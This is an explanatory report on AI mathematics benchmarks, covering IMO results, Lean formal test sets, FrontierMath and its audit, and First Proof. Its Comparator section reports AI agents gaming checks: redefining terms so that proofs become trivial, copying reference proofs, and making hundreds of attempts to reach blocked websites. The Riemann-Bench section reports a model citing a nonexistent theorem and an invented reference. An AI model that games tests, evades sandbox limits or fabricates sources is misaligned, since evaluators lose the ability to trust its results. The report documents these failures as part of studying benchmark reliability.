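An experiment with public models supports that view. On their own, the models did not come close to gold, and the top one got less than 40% even when the MathArena team took the best of 32 attempts. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, by Huang and Yang, puts the same models in a loop. The model writes a proof and tries to improve it, a second call to the model looks for errors, and the proof goes back for correction until it passes repeated checks. In this loop, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the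 six problems. An early version of the work gave the model hints on two problems, such as a suggestion to use induction, but the later version gave no hints.

### Perfect scores in 2026

At the 2026 IMO in Shanghai, two Chinese companies reported perfect scores, Huawei with a system called Celia and the social media company Xiaohongshu (RedNote in English) with dots-note-3.0. Seven of the 666 human contestants got full marks. According to GMA's *AI catches up with humans to score 100% at top math contest*, the IMO gave the companies the problems after the contestants had finished and set a deadline for their answers. Xiaohongshu said it allowed no human intervention and submitted its solutions to the organisers for grading.

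| Year | System | Points | Gold cutoff | Time | Markers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 | 29 | Up to three days | Gowers and Myers |
| 2025 | OpenAI's experimental model | 35 | 35 | 4.5 hours per paper | Former medallists |
| 2025 | Gemini Deep Think | 35 | 35 | 4.5 hours per paper | IMO coordinators |
| 2026 | Xiaohongshu's dots-note-3.0 | 42 | 29 | Fixed deadline | IMO organisers |
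| 2026 | Huawei's Celia | 42 | 29 | Fixed deadline | – |

Full marks did not require a special system. Deedy Das, an investor, gave the problems to models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and reported 42 points for all four. *DeepSeek wins IMO gold on 12 cents*, by the software company Cline, describes a separate test with anonymous proofs and a marking scheme. It reports 42 points for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and says a much cheaper DeepSeek model also passed the gold cutoff. The IMO no longer separates the best models, though it can still distinguish cheap models from one another.

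The Grand Challenge's demand for openness may also be within reach. Chen (2026) reported in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad* that Xiaohongshu planned to release dots-note-3.0 as open source "in the near future".

### Medals and research

Many mathematicians said in 2025 that the medals showed little about AI's ability to do research. Like other contest questions, IMO problems have short, known solutions, and solving them doesn't require learning or building a large theory. They come from only four areas (algebra, combinatorics, geometry and number theory). Contestants have a few hours to solve them, while research problems can take nine years, according to Scientific American.

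Willison (2025) quotes the mathematician Daniel Litt, who asked whether an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, was clearly on the horizon. "Obviously not," he answered. He suspected that AI systems lacked abilities that long projects require, such as long-term planning and consistency, but said some of these obstacles might fall soon. In *DeepMind and OpenAI achieve IMO Gold. What does it all mean?*, Marcus pointed out that many olympiad stars became competent but unremarkable mathematicians, and called a prediction of world-class AI mathematicians within a year "pure fantasy".

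The opposing case began when OpenAI announced its gold medal and credited it to general-purpose reinforcement learning and more computing per question, methods that should also work outside contests. *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* gives the company's estimates of how long the best people need for one question: 0.1 minutes on GSM8K, 1 on MATH, 10 on the AIME and 100 at the IMO. A year of full-time research is about 120,000 minutes, or about three more tenfold increases beyond the IMO.

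AI systems covered that distance faster than sceptics expected. In May 2026, ten months after the gold medals, an OpenAI model settled Erdős's unit distance problem. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026).

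These results refute the prediction that research was far off, but they don't prove that olympiad training led to the research success. The systems that solved the research problems were newer than the 2025 medallists and had improved in many other ways. A medal is also a poor way to compare research ability, because the four models in Das's test all have the same perfect score, which can't help a mathematician choose between them.

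## Proofs checked by computer

Olympiad examiners check a proof by reading every line. In a formal test a computer checks it, so researchers can set hundreds of problems and let each model try them many times.

### What the model gets and what it writes

Each problem in a formal test is a Lean statement with a blank where the proof should go. Tsoukalas, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *PutnamBench*, give a sample from the 1988 Putnam competition. It asks for a proof that the product of any two whole numbers greater than 1 equals xy + yz + zx + 1 for some positive integers x, y and z. Slightly simplified, the model gets this:

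```
theorem composite (a b : ℤ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
    ∃ x y z : ℤ, 0 < x ∧ 0 < y ∧ 0 < z ∧ x*y + y*z + z*x + 1 = a*b := by
  sorry
```

`sorry` is Lean's placeholder for a missing proof. The model has to replace it, and here one line is enough:

```
  exact ⟨a - 1, b - 1, 1, by linarith, by linarith, by norm_num, by ring⟩
```

The first three entries are the model's values for x, y and z. The other four prove that each value is positive and that the equation holds. Lean accepts the file. If the model had given z = 2, the two sides would differ by a + b − 2, and Lean would report an error at `ring`.

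### Statements that don't match the problem

Lean rejects a statement that makes no sense, such as one that adds a number to a triangle. It can't tell whether a sensible statement matches the original problem. Suppose someone translates "positive integers" as ℕ, Lean's natural numbers, and leaves out the three conditions that x, y and z are above zero:

```
theorem composite' (a b : ℕ) (ha : 2 ≤ a) (hb : 2 ≤ b) :
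    ∃ x y z : ℕ, x*y + y*z + z*x + 1 = a*b
```

This would be correct if the natural numbers started at 1, but in Lean they start at 0. The choice x = ab − 1, y = 1, z = 0 therefore always works, and a model can get full credit without solving the Putnam problem.

Other mistranslations turn a true claim into a false one, so even a perfect prover fails the problem. When Tsoukalas (2024) announced PutnamBench to the Lean community, he warned that some statements probably contained mistakes. The company Logical Intelligence later ran its prover, Aleph, on the whole set, giving it the English problems as well as the Lean versions. According to the company's *Aleph prover* (2026), Aleph found and corrected 27 faulty statements, about 4% of the total. People checked each correction.

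### Autoformalization

Writing the statements by hand is slow. For the FATE algebra tests, five Lean specialists needed five workshops to translate 200 problems, and two reviewers each spent more than 20 hours checking the results. In autoformalization, a model does the translation, but its output still has to be checked. Lean must at least accept the statement as well-formed, but this check is not enough, since the faulty version above passes it.

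If a trusted Lean version already exists, a program can try to prove that it and the new translation imply each other. But any two true statements imply each other, because a prover can prove either one without using the other. Both versions of the Putnam problem are true, so a strong enough prover would prove them equivalent. The check is useful only if the prover is limited to simple steps, and then it may reject good translations that are phrased very differently. New mathematics usually has no trusted version to compare with.

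Another method has a second model translate the Lean statement back into prose and scores how close the result is to the original. *Improving Lean4 Autoformalization via Cycle Consistency Fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on this score. These models gave theorems and hypotheses more meaningful names, which helped the second model recover the original wording. But names don't affect what a Lean statement means, so a wrong statement with a good name could score well. The paper also describes a good translation that got a low score.

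Test makers therefore still rely on people to check translations. For its Erdős test, Epoch AI used a model to translate 17 problems that had no Lean version, and Thomas Bloom reviewed every statement. Skipping this step is risky. In May 2026, Meta published error-filled Lean versions of 26 mathematics textbooks, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*.

### What Comparator checks

A correct statement is not much use if the model can change what it means. Lwin (2026), in *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, describes a problem about the greatest element of a set, where a submission can redefine "greatest element" to mean "element". The theorem looks the same, but the model no longer has to prove that nothing in the set is larger.

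Comparator, a program from the organisation that develops Lean, guards against this. It checks that the submission's statement, and every definition the statement depends on, are identical to those in a trusted copy of the problem. It then checks that the proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms. `sorry` counts as an extra axiom, so an unfinished proof fails. Finally, Comparator runs the whole proof through Lean's kernel again, because a file can contain an instruction that turns kernel checking off. Users can add a second, independent kernel called nanoda, in case the first has a bug.

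A submission that passes proves the trusted statement, unless the kernel or Comparator itself has a fault, but the proof may still be copied. Some of Lwin's agents found reference proofs on the computer or the web and submitted nearly identical text. In a later test with the network blocked, agents working on 26 of 86 tasks made 425 attempts to reach public code sites.

### The test sets and their scores

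The oldest of the main sets, miniF2F, dates from 2021 and has 488 problems, half of them for testing, from school courses and contests such as the AIME and the IMO. `tidy`, a Lean command that tries routine steps without machine learning, proved 18% of the test problems. Llemma, an open language model, proved only 26.2% in October 2023, according to OpenCodePapers' *automated theorem proving on minif2f test*. By late 2025 the best provers were close to 100%, leaving little room to measure further progress.

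ProofNet followed in 2022, with 371 exercises from undergraduate textbooks. The best score in Wizwand's *theorem proving*, a collection of results, is 47.3%, achieved by the specialised model LongCat-Flash-Prover with 32 attempts per problem. Current systems can probably do better, because several have since solved every problem in the harder PutnamBench.

PutnamBench has 672 Lean problems from past Putnam competitions. In July 2024, when it had 640, the methods its creators tried solved only one problem between them, the one shown above, which is among the easiest in the contest's history. By January 2026, according to a table in *A Minimal Agent for Automated Theorem Proving* (2026), GPT-5 had solved 28 problems when limited to ten calls to Lean, ByteDance's Seed-Prover 1.5 had solved 581, and Aleph had solved 668. According to Logical Intelligence, Aleph had solved all 672 by 25 August.

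The test is saturated, so the remaining difference between the systems is cost. Aleph's proofs cost $74 each on average. In Lwin's test, Claude Opus 5 solved all 672 problems for an average of $4.72 each, and Lwin lists another system, built on DeepSeek V4, that solved them all for an average of 17 cents each.

These scores slightly overstate the systems' ability. About 60% of the original problems ask for an answer as well as a proof, and finding the answer can be the hardest part. PutnamBench has one version that supplies the answer and one that leaves it blank, and the perfect scores are for the first. Prose solutions have also been in print for decades, so a model may only need to translate an argument it has already seen.

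The FATE sets cover abstract and commutative algebra, which is closer to what research mathematicians do. *FATE* (Jiang, He and colleagues, 2025) describes three levels: 150 textbook exercises (FATE-M), 100 problems from honours and graduate courses (FATE-H), and 100 at or above the level of a PhD qualifying exam (FATE-X). PhD students and postdocs in algebra had half an hour per problem and solved 73% of their FATE-H problems and 21% of their FATE-X problems.

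A model's score on formal proofs can be far below its accuracy in prose. The models usually wrote a prose proof first and then translated it into Lean, so Jiang and colleagues had experts mark the prose separately. DeepSeek-R1's prose was correct on 71% of FATE-H and 33% of FATE-X, yet the model produced no valid Lean proof on either set in 64 attempts per problem. In 70 of the 71 cases where the FATE-H prose was right, the Lean version used theorems that don't exist in Mathlib or used real ones incorrectly. Nearly all also had errors in the Lean language. DeepSeek-Prover-V2, trained specially to write Lean, proved 3% of FATE-H in Lean, but its prose was correct on only 39%.

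Three months later, *M2F* (2026) reported that an automated system had solved 96 of the 100 FATE-H problems. It solved another with light help from an expert, and one of the remaining three was wrongly stated, so FATE-H is saturated as well. No system solved any FATE-X problems in the 2025 tests.

LeanEval, a 2026 set, consists of hard theorems, most of which already have a published proof. Anyone can propose a problem or submit a solution. In lean-eval's *Lean AI formalization leaderboard*, the maintainer says the set was meant to be mostly out of reach of public models at launch. Seed Prover led an early version of the leaderboard with 45 solutions. By mid-October 2026, the leaderboard listed Axiom Prover, from the company Axiom Math, with 264 and the Humanfia team with 262. Both solved the three-dimensional Kakeya conjecture, which mathematicians had proved only in 2025.

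These totals are not a controlled comparison. Teams choose how much to spend, and Humanfia started some runs with notes on how to approach the proof and a few Lean lemmas written for the purpose. The maintainer also screened the problems with an AI prover called Aristotle and usually dropped any that it solved with a single query, which puts Aristotle at a disadvantage on the leaderboard.

| Test set | Year | Lean problems | Early score | Latest score | Saturated |
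|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| miniF2F | 2021 | 488 | 18% | Near 100% (2025) | Yes |
| ProofNet | 2022 | 371 | – | 47.3% (2026) | Unclear |
| PutnamBench | 2024 | 672 | 1 of 640 | 100% (August 2026) | Yes |
| FATE-H | 2025 | 100 | 3% | 96% (February 2026) | Yes |
| FATE-X | 2025 | 100 | 0% | 0% (2025) | Unclear |
| LeanEval | 2026 | Growing | 45 solved | 264 solved (October 2026) | Unclear |

### What a Lean score leaves out

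As with the unit distance proof, a model has to prove any theorem that Mathlib lacks before it can use it. *AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) measured how much work this takes. It gave nine models 341 theorems from 24 advanced texts, each needing theory that Mathlib lacked, along with the textbook proof and up to $200 per problem. GPT-6 Astra completed 281, and 59 were not completed by any model. In Astra's successful solutions, 94% of the code that counted towards the proof was in supporting definitions and lemmas.

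Some subjects can't yet be tested this way because Mathlib lacks the definitions needed to state their problems. Test makers can add a few definitions. Jiang and colleagues had to do this for 38% of the problems in FATE-X, adding an average of 2.4 to each, and LeanEval accepts about a page of them. Tests leave out areas that would need many more, so a high score is evidence only about the parts of mathematics that Lean users have already formalized.

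Formal scores also reflect skill at writing Lean as well as mathematical ability, and they depend heavily on whether the model can run Lean while it works. On 230 of the AutoformBench tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 when it could test and correct its proofs, but only six when it had to answer in a single reply. Jiang and colleagues had tested models without this feedback, so some of the jump on FATE-H probably came from better harnesses rather than greater mathematical ability.

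These limits changed quickly in 2026. In early September, Anthropic announced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken a swarm of AI agents 11 days and 13 million lines of code. By November the company could do this in 30 hours, according to Quanta Magazine. That month Axiom Math formalized the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof runs to tens of thousands of pages, and said it had found 96 minor errors in 47 published papers in the process. It also formalized the Stacks Project, a huge online textbook of algebraic geometry. Johan Commelin, who directs the Mathlib Initiative, called Axiom's work impressive.

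Projects like these make it more plausible that missing background will stop being an obstacle, but they help a model in a test only if the test harness includes the new code. They were also far too large for a benchmark's budget of $200 or $300 per problem.

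## FrontierMath: hard unpublished problems with checkable answers

Stating a research-level problem in Lean can take pages of definitions, and marking a prose proof takes an expert's time. FrontierMath, which Epoch AI introduced in November 2024, requires neither because it checks only final answers. GSM8K and the AIME do the same, but FrontierMath's problems are new, secret and much harder. Epoch AI has since added two sets of unsolved problems under the same name, so the original test is now called FrontierMath Tiers 1–4.

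### How the problems work

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the first problems, including professors, IMO question writers and Fields Medal winners. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes the rules they had to follow. Each problem must be new, and its answer must be an exact object, such as a whole number, a matrix or a formula, so that a program can compare it with the correct answer. Someone who guesses without doing the mathematics should have less than a 1% chance of being right.

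Problems about deep mathematics can have numerical answers. One sample problem concerns Artin's primitive root conjecture. Dividing the powers of 2 (2, 4, 8, 16 and so on) by 5 gives the remainders 2, 4, 3 and 1, which is every remainder except zero. Dividing them by 7 gives only 2, 4 and 1. Artin's conjecture predicts that primes like 5 make up about 37.4% of all primes. A test problem can require the first six digits of a similar proportion. Counting primes by computer is impractical, because a million primes give only about three reliable digits and six digits would take about a trillion, so the model has to find the formula for the proportion.

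Tiers 1 to 3 contained 300 problems, ranging from undergraduate to advanced graduate level. Tier 4, which mathematicians finished in June 2025, added 50 at research level. According to Digital Applied (2026), each Tier 4 problem came out of a project that took a professor or postdoc several weeks. Epoch AI published ten problems from the lower tiers and two from Tier 4, and kept the other 338 private. A model submits its answer as a short Python function, which has 30 seconds to run.

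Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, looked at some of the harder problems in 2024. He thought that in the near term, only a real expert could solve them, or a semi-expert such as a graduate student in a related field, perhaps working with an AI and algebra software. Timothy Gowers had no idea how to solve the ones he saw.

However, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that problems with numerical answers are surprisingly difficult to make creative, based on its author's experience helping to choose them for contests. On the AIME, the main idea is usually obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and the difficulty is in the calculation.

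### OpenAI's money and access

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath, but many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know that. The first public acknowledgement came on 20 December 2024, the day OpenAI announced its model o3 and reported that it had scored just over 25% on the test. In a January 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a contractor complained about the secrecy. Epoch AI had made contributors sign confidentiality agreements and told them not to email about the problems, so most of them probably assumed that no AI company would see their work.

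OpenAI owned FrontierMath. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and had access to all of them and to the solutions for all but 50. Epoch AI could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else. For Tier 4, OpenAI got 28 of the 48 private problems and their solutions, and Epoch AI held out the other 20.

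Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI companies, called OpenAI's presentation of o3 "manipulative and disgraceful" (Meyer, 2025, *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*). Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, apologised. He said that the contract had prevented disclosure until around the launch of o3, and that OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on the problems. Epoch AI later conceded that it could have told contributors that an unnamed AI company was paying.

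Several commenters wanted the promise in writing. Others thought it did not address the main danger, which was that OpenAI could run many small experimental models on the problems and keep whichever training methods raised the score, without training on the problems themselves. Elliot Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, believed o3's score was genuine but said he could not vouch for it until Epoch AI had finished a held-out set and tested the model on it.

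If OpenAI's access had inflated its scores, its models should do better on the problems the company had seen. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* makes this comparison for GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March 2026. On Tiers 1–3, the model solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the rest. On Tier 4, it solved 25% of the problems OpenAI had and 55% of the held-out ones. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the larger one was in the opposite direction from what inflated scores would produce.

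Results from other companies are better evidence on whether high scores depend on access to the problems. OpenAI is the only developer that has them, yet Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026, well ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. High scores therefore don't require access, but access may still have helped o3 in 2024.

### An estimated ceiling

Epoch AI first ran the test in 2024 on six models, including GPT-4o, o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and none solved more than 2% of the problems. By October 2025, the best single run on Tiers 1–3 had reached 29%. On Tier 4, GPT-5 Pro set a record by solving six of the 48 problems (13%), one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. A second run of GPT-5 Pro also solved six, though not the same six, and the two runs solved eight different problems between them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*.

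Because results differed between runs, Epoch AI tried to estimate how many problems models could solve at all. For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025), it ran GPT-5 32 times on the 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3. Lucky guesses are very rare on FrontierMath, so one correct answer in many attempts is good evidence that a model can solve a problem.

| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling |
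|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 points |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 points |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 points |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 points |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 points |

Earlier evidence suggested that pass@N grows in proportion to the logarithm of N, so each doubling of N would add the same amount and a model would solve everything given enough attempts. But for GPT-5, each doubling added about one point less than the one before. If the pattern continued, going from 32 attempts to 64 would add about half a point and later doublings nothing, so Epoch AI put GPT-5's limit below 50%. As a check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten problems that no model had solved, and GPT-5 solved none.

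The models had solved 165 of the 290 problems, or 57%, at least once across all the runs that Epoch AI had on file. Most of these had been solved by more than one system. The main exceptions were 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent solved, probably because it could search the web. Epoch AI estimated a ceiling of 70% by adding 7 percentage points for further runs of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent and 6 for everything else. It assumed that up to 10% of the problems contained errors, which left about 20% out of reach for the models of the time.

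Scores kept rising over the winter. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, and in March 2026 GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38%. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved a Tier 4 problem that no model had solved before, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author had not known about the preprint. A mathematician would welcome such a find, but it means the problem was easier than its author thought.

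### The audit of June 2026

FrontierMath's problems contained far more errors than an early check had suggested. In 2024, second reviewers found errors in about one in 20 of a random sample. In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. People then checked the flagged problems, and Epoch AI released a corrected version of the benchmark on 12 June.

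| | Original problems | Corrected | Removed | Remaining | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

Errors can occur in a problem's statement as well as in its answer. One public problem was misstated, and several models correctly answered it as written (281,718,171,540), but its author had intended a different answer.

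A model that solves such a problem gets no credit. If a share f of the problems have this kind of fault and a model solves a share p of the others, its score is about p × (1 − f). When 40% of the problems are faulty, a perfect model scores 60%.

GPT-5.5 is a useful case, because Digital Applied reports that its Tier 4 score rose from about 35% on the old version to about 73% on the new one. That corresponds to 17 of 48 private problems before the audit and 30 of 41 after it. Assume that all the errors were in private problems and that each one cost the model the point:

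1. Of the 48 old problems, 7 + 12 = 19 were faulty, which leaves 29 sound ones.
2. GPT-5.5 solved 17 of those 29, or 59%.
3. At the same rate on the corrected set, it would solve about 24 of 41 problems and score 59%.

The faulty problems account for about 24 of the 38 points, so the other 14 must have another cause. Even if GPT-5.5 had solved all 12 corrected problems, they would account for only 29 points. Chance probably played a part, since a score near 59% on 41 problems has a standard error of about 7.7 points. The settings may also have differed between the two runs.

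The same calculation is more accurate for GPT-5.4 Pro. The model had solved 18 of the old Tier 4 problems, which is 62% of the 29 sound ones. The Aggregate Digest (2026) lists its score on the corrected set as 58.5%. On Tiers 1–3, the calculation predicts a rise from 50% to 87%, and the listed score is 82.5%.

Errors also explain much of the ceiling that Epoch AI had estimated in October 2025. With fatal errors in about a third of the problems, even a perfect model could have scored only about 67%, however many attempts it made. Epoch AI's estimate was just under 70%, so it probably reflected the limits of the answer key as much as those of the models.

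Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable. Claude Fable 5's 88% in June is 50 points higher than GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% in March, but the gap is 29 points when both models are scored on the corrected problems.

| Date | Model | Version | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Original | Under 2% | – |
| December 2024 | o3 (OpenAI's own test) | Original | 25% | – |
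| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | Original | – | 13% |
| Late 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Original | 38% | 19% |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 50% | 38% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | Corrected | 82% | 59% |
| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Corrected | – | 73% |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Corrected | 87% | 88% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Corrected | – | 98% |

The June results for Claude Fable 5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. OpenAI reported a score of 98% for GPT-6 Astra at its release, which means the model missed one of 41 problems.

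### Stricter checking and a hidden time limit

The company Surge AI checked its problems more strictly. *Riemann-Bench* (Garre, Knutsen et al., 2026) describes 25 private problems that mathematicians had encountered in their own research and that often took them weeks to solve. Surge AI accepted a problem only after two other experts had each solved it from scratch, without seeing the author's solution.

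In April 2026 Garre and colleagues ran each model 100 times on each problem. The best models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, each got 6% of their attempts right. The researchers concluded that research-level mathematics was still beyond the models, although they noted that Google's AI co-mathematician, a system built from AI agents, had scored 48% on FrontierMath's Tier 4.

A model failed on one example problem, which asks for the number of certain algebraic structures built from infinite series whose exponents can be any real numbers. An expert estimated that the problem would take 40 to 50 hours to solve. The model replaced the structures with an unrelated theory, justified this with a nonexistent theorem and an invented reference, and answered 2²⁹⁹.

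But the low scores were partly due to the test conditions. Garre and colleagues wrote that they had put no artificial limits on tokens or on how the models worked. Surge AI later disclosed that the first runs had stopped after an hour. It removed the time limit and repeated the tests when the models' services were more stable. The same models then scored far higher, with GPT-5.2 rising from 2% to 37.6% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 6% to 27.2%, according to the *Riemann-bench* leaderboard. GPT-5.6 Sol now leads with 74.4%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 72%. Each problem is worth four percentage points, so the 2.4-point gap between them means very little.

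### Exercises at the edge of research

In spring 2026, 49 mathematicians wrote 100 hard questions, most of them during a three-day workshop at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig. They based the questions on published research but went further than a paper would, for instance by working out an example too long to print. Each question had to have a single answer that was hard to guess.

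One question asks how many arrangements of the numbers 1 to 20 have exactly 30 inversions and avoid the patterns 1324 and 2314. An inversion is a pair in which the larger number comes first. An arrangement contains 1324 if some four of its numbers, read from left to right, are ordered like 1, 3, 2, 4. With only the numbers 1 to 4 and one inversion, the candidates are 2134, 1324 and 1243, and excluding 1324 gives an answer of 2. With 20 numbers there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ arrangements, so a solver has to find structure instead of listing them.

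*Benchmarks in Leipzig* (Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues, 2026) reports four rounds of tests. The last column gives the number of questions that no model had solved by the end of each round.

| Date | Attempts per question | Solved by the best model | Still unsolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2026 | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May 2026 | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June 2026 | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September 2026 | 1 | 91 | 1 |

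The first round probably makes the models look weaker than they were. A question entered the set only if at most three of five leading models had just answered it correctly, so the organisers tended to keep questions that a model had missed by bad luck. The later rounds also used different models and settings. In September, unlike in the first round, the models could run code. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions without code, often using up its tokens on repeated web searches, and 90 with code and a higher effort setting.

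Models were also inconsistent. In the second round, GPT-5.5 solved 75 questions at least once in 20 attempts but only 27 every time. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 44 at least once, but only 15% of its runs were correct. Many attempts by a weak model can sometimes beat one attempt by a strong model. In May, weaker models had already solved two of the four questions that every model missed in September.

Stump and colleagues concluded that exercise-style questions about published research can no longer usefully test the best models, though they still separate the weaker ones. They also expect scores on their set to keep rising for reasons unrelated to mathematical ability, because the questions have been public since June and the papers behind them will end up in training data. They therefore treat the dated results, rather than any single number, as the outcome of the project.

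Like Epoch AI, the organisers used AI to help find errors. After a language model reviewed the questions, they revised 12 and removed three. They later corrected four more answers, changing three of them to the answer that GPT-5.5 Pro had given. Such corrections are necessary, but they can favour the models. The organisers rechecked the questions that no model had solved, while a wrong answer in the key would attract less attention if a model had given the same answer.

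### Proofs taken from papers

Another way to make a test harder is to go back to asking for proofs. *TCS-Bench* (Paparas, van Wijland and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 statements from papers at the three main conferences in theoretical computer science, which studies what computers can do and how fast. For each one, a model gets the definitions and earlier results it needs, in at most 10,000 tokens, and has to prove the statement without internet access.

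The researchers map which results in a paper depend on which others, so they can adjust the difficulty by choosing which lemmas to give the model. If a theorem follows from lemma C, and C follows from lemmas A and B, the easy version gives the model all three. A harder version leaves out C, so the model has to discover and prove it.

A language model grades each proof by reading it four times alongside the published one, and the proof passes if the model accepts it at least three times. The model agreed with human experts on more than 90% of 100 test proofs, but the researchers seem to have tuned its instructions on the same proofs, so it may do worse on new ones.

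GPT-5.6 Pro solved 68% of the tasks. If the marker wrongly rejects 10% of good proofs and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones, a model that really solves 72.5% would score 68% (0.9 × 72.5 + 0.1 × 27.5). Small score differences are therefore weak evidence that one system is better than another. Claude Opus 5 scored only 33%, but it ran out of tokens before answering on 162 of the 300 tasks.

Google's harness, Colosseum, got the top score of 71% with two weaker models. Inside the harness, each model alone solved about 55% of the tasks. Colosseum had one model criticise the other's proof and used the criticism to choose which of the two proofs to submit. This worked because the models judged each other's proofs much better than their own.

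### What a 98% score means for research

GPT-6 Astra's score on Tier 4 is strong evidence that a model can work out answers that take specialists days or weeks, in many areas of mathematics and without human help. Greg Burnham of Epoch AI called the result "end of one era, start of another". Less than two years earlier, Tao had expected such problems to need at least a graduate student.

Tier 4 doesn't require proofs. In the example about primes, a model could get full marks by using an unproved formula, even though proving that formula might be the whole problem for a mathematician.

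Whoever writes a FrontierMath problem has already found its answer. When GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% on Tier 4, it solved none of the problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems, Epoch AI's set of unsolved questions. Epoch AI reports that GPT-6 Astra got only 3% on the Erdős problems. The 95-point gap does not measure how much harder it is to work without a known answer, because the Erdős problems are also more difficult.

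Models were becoming more useful to mathematicians during the same months. According to Epoch AI's *AI in math*, the share of mathematics preprints that acknowledged using AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August. In August, 6% of preprints credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Some of the rise may come from authors being more willing to admit using AI.

In May 2026, before the last scores came in, Burnham argued that a new test would have to give up at least one of four things: text-only questions, short tasks, easy marking, and problems that human experts can do better than AI. For the Erdős set, Epoch AI kept the marking automatic but gave up the requirement that human experts do better than AI.

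## First Proof: unpublished lemmas marked by referees

Eleven mathematicians started First Proof in February 2026 to test AI on questions that had come up in their own research. Many of these are lemmas, smaller results used to prove a larger one. The contributor has already proved each result but has not posted the proof anywhere, so a model is very unlikely to have seen it in training. FrontierMath relies on automatic marking, but in First Proof each AI system has to write out a full proof, which specialists judge much as they would referee a journal paper.

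### The open challenge of February 2026

For the first batch, the organisers posted ten questions whose proofs ran to at most five pages, and kept the answers encrypted for a week. Anyone could try the questions. The rules barred mathematical help from people, but nobody enforced them, and the organisers did not mark the entries. Mathematicians discussed the solutions on a message board instead.

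Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences reports that the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check and could not always tell how much of the work an AI had done alone. For example, according to OpenAI's *First Proof submissions*, people picked the best of a few attempts to submit for some problems. Howlett (2026) reports in *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* that the companies' internal systems did far better than their public models.

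Google DeepMind tried the questions with Aletheia, a research agent that it also ran on hundreds of open Erdős problems. Aletheia works in a loop:

1. A generator writes a proof.
2. A verifier reads the proof and accepts it, sends it for repair or rejects it.
3. A reviser repairs a proof that the verifier thinks fixable and sends it back. If the verifier rejects a proof, the generator starts again.

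The loop ends when the verifier accepts a proof or the attempts run out. If they run out, Aletheia gives no answer. Its reliability depends heavily on the verifier. Suppose the generator is right 20% of the time, and the verifier accepts 80% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones. In each round, the verifier accepts a correct proof with probability 16% and a wrong one with probability 8%, so two thirds of the final answers are correct. If the verifier accepted only 2% of wrong proofs, 91% of the final answers would be correct.

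Aletheia answered six of the ten First Proof problems and offered no solution to the other four. A majority of the experts Google DeepMind consulted accepted each of the six answers, though they disagreed about one.

### How a refereed round works

For the second batch, the organisers ran the systems themselves and paid referees to mark the answers. They describe the round in *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026):

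1. From March to May, mathematicians submitted questions that needed an unusual idea and had a proof of at most eight pages. Each contributor wrote a sealed statement of what was new in the proof and how hard it had been to find, and agreed not to work for an AI company until the end of September.
2. In late April, contributors tried their questions on public models, through a service that kept no data, with a 30-minute limit. The organisers dropped two questions that turned out to follow quickly from published work. The models solved none of the ten that made the final set. A specialist also refereed each human proof.
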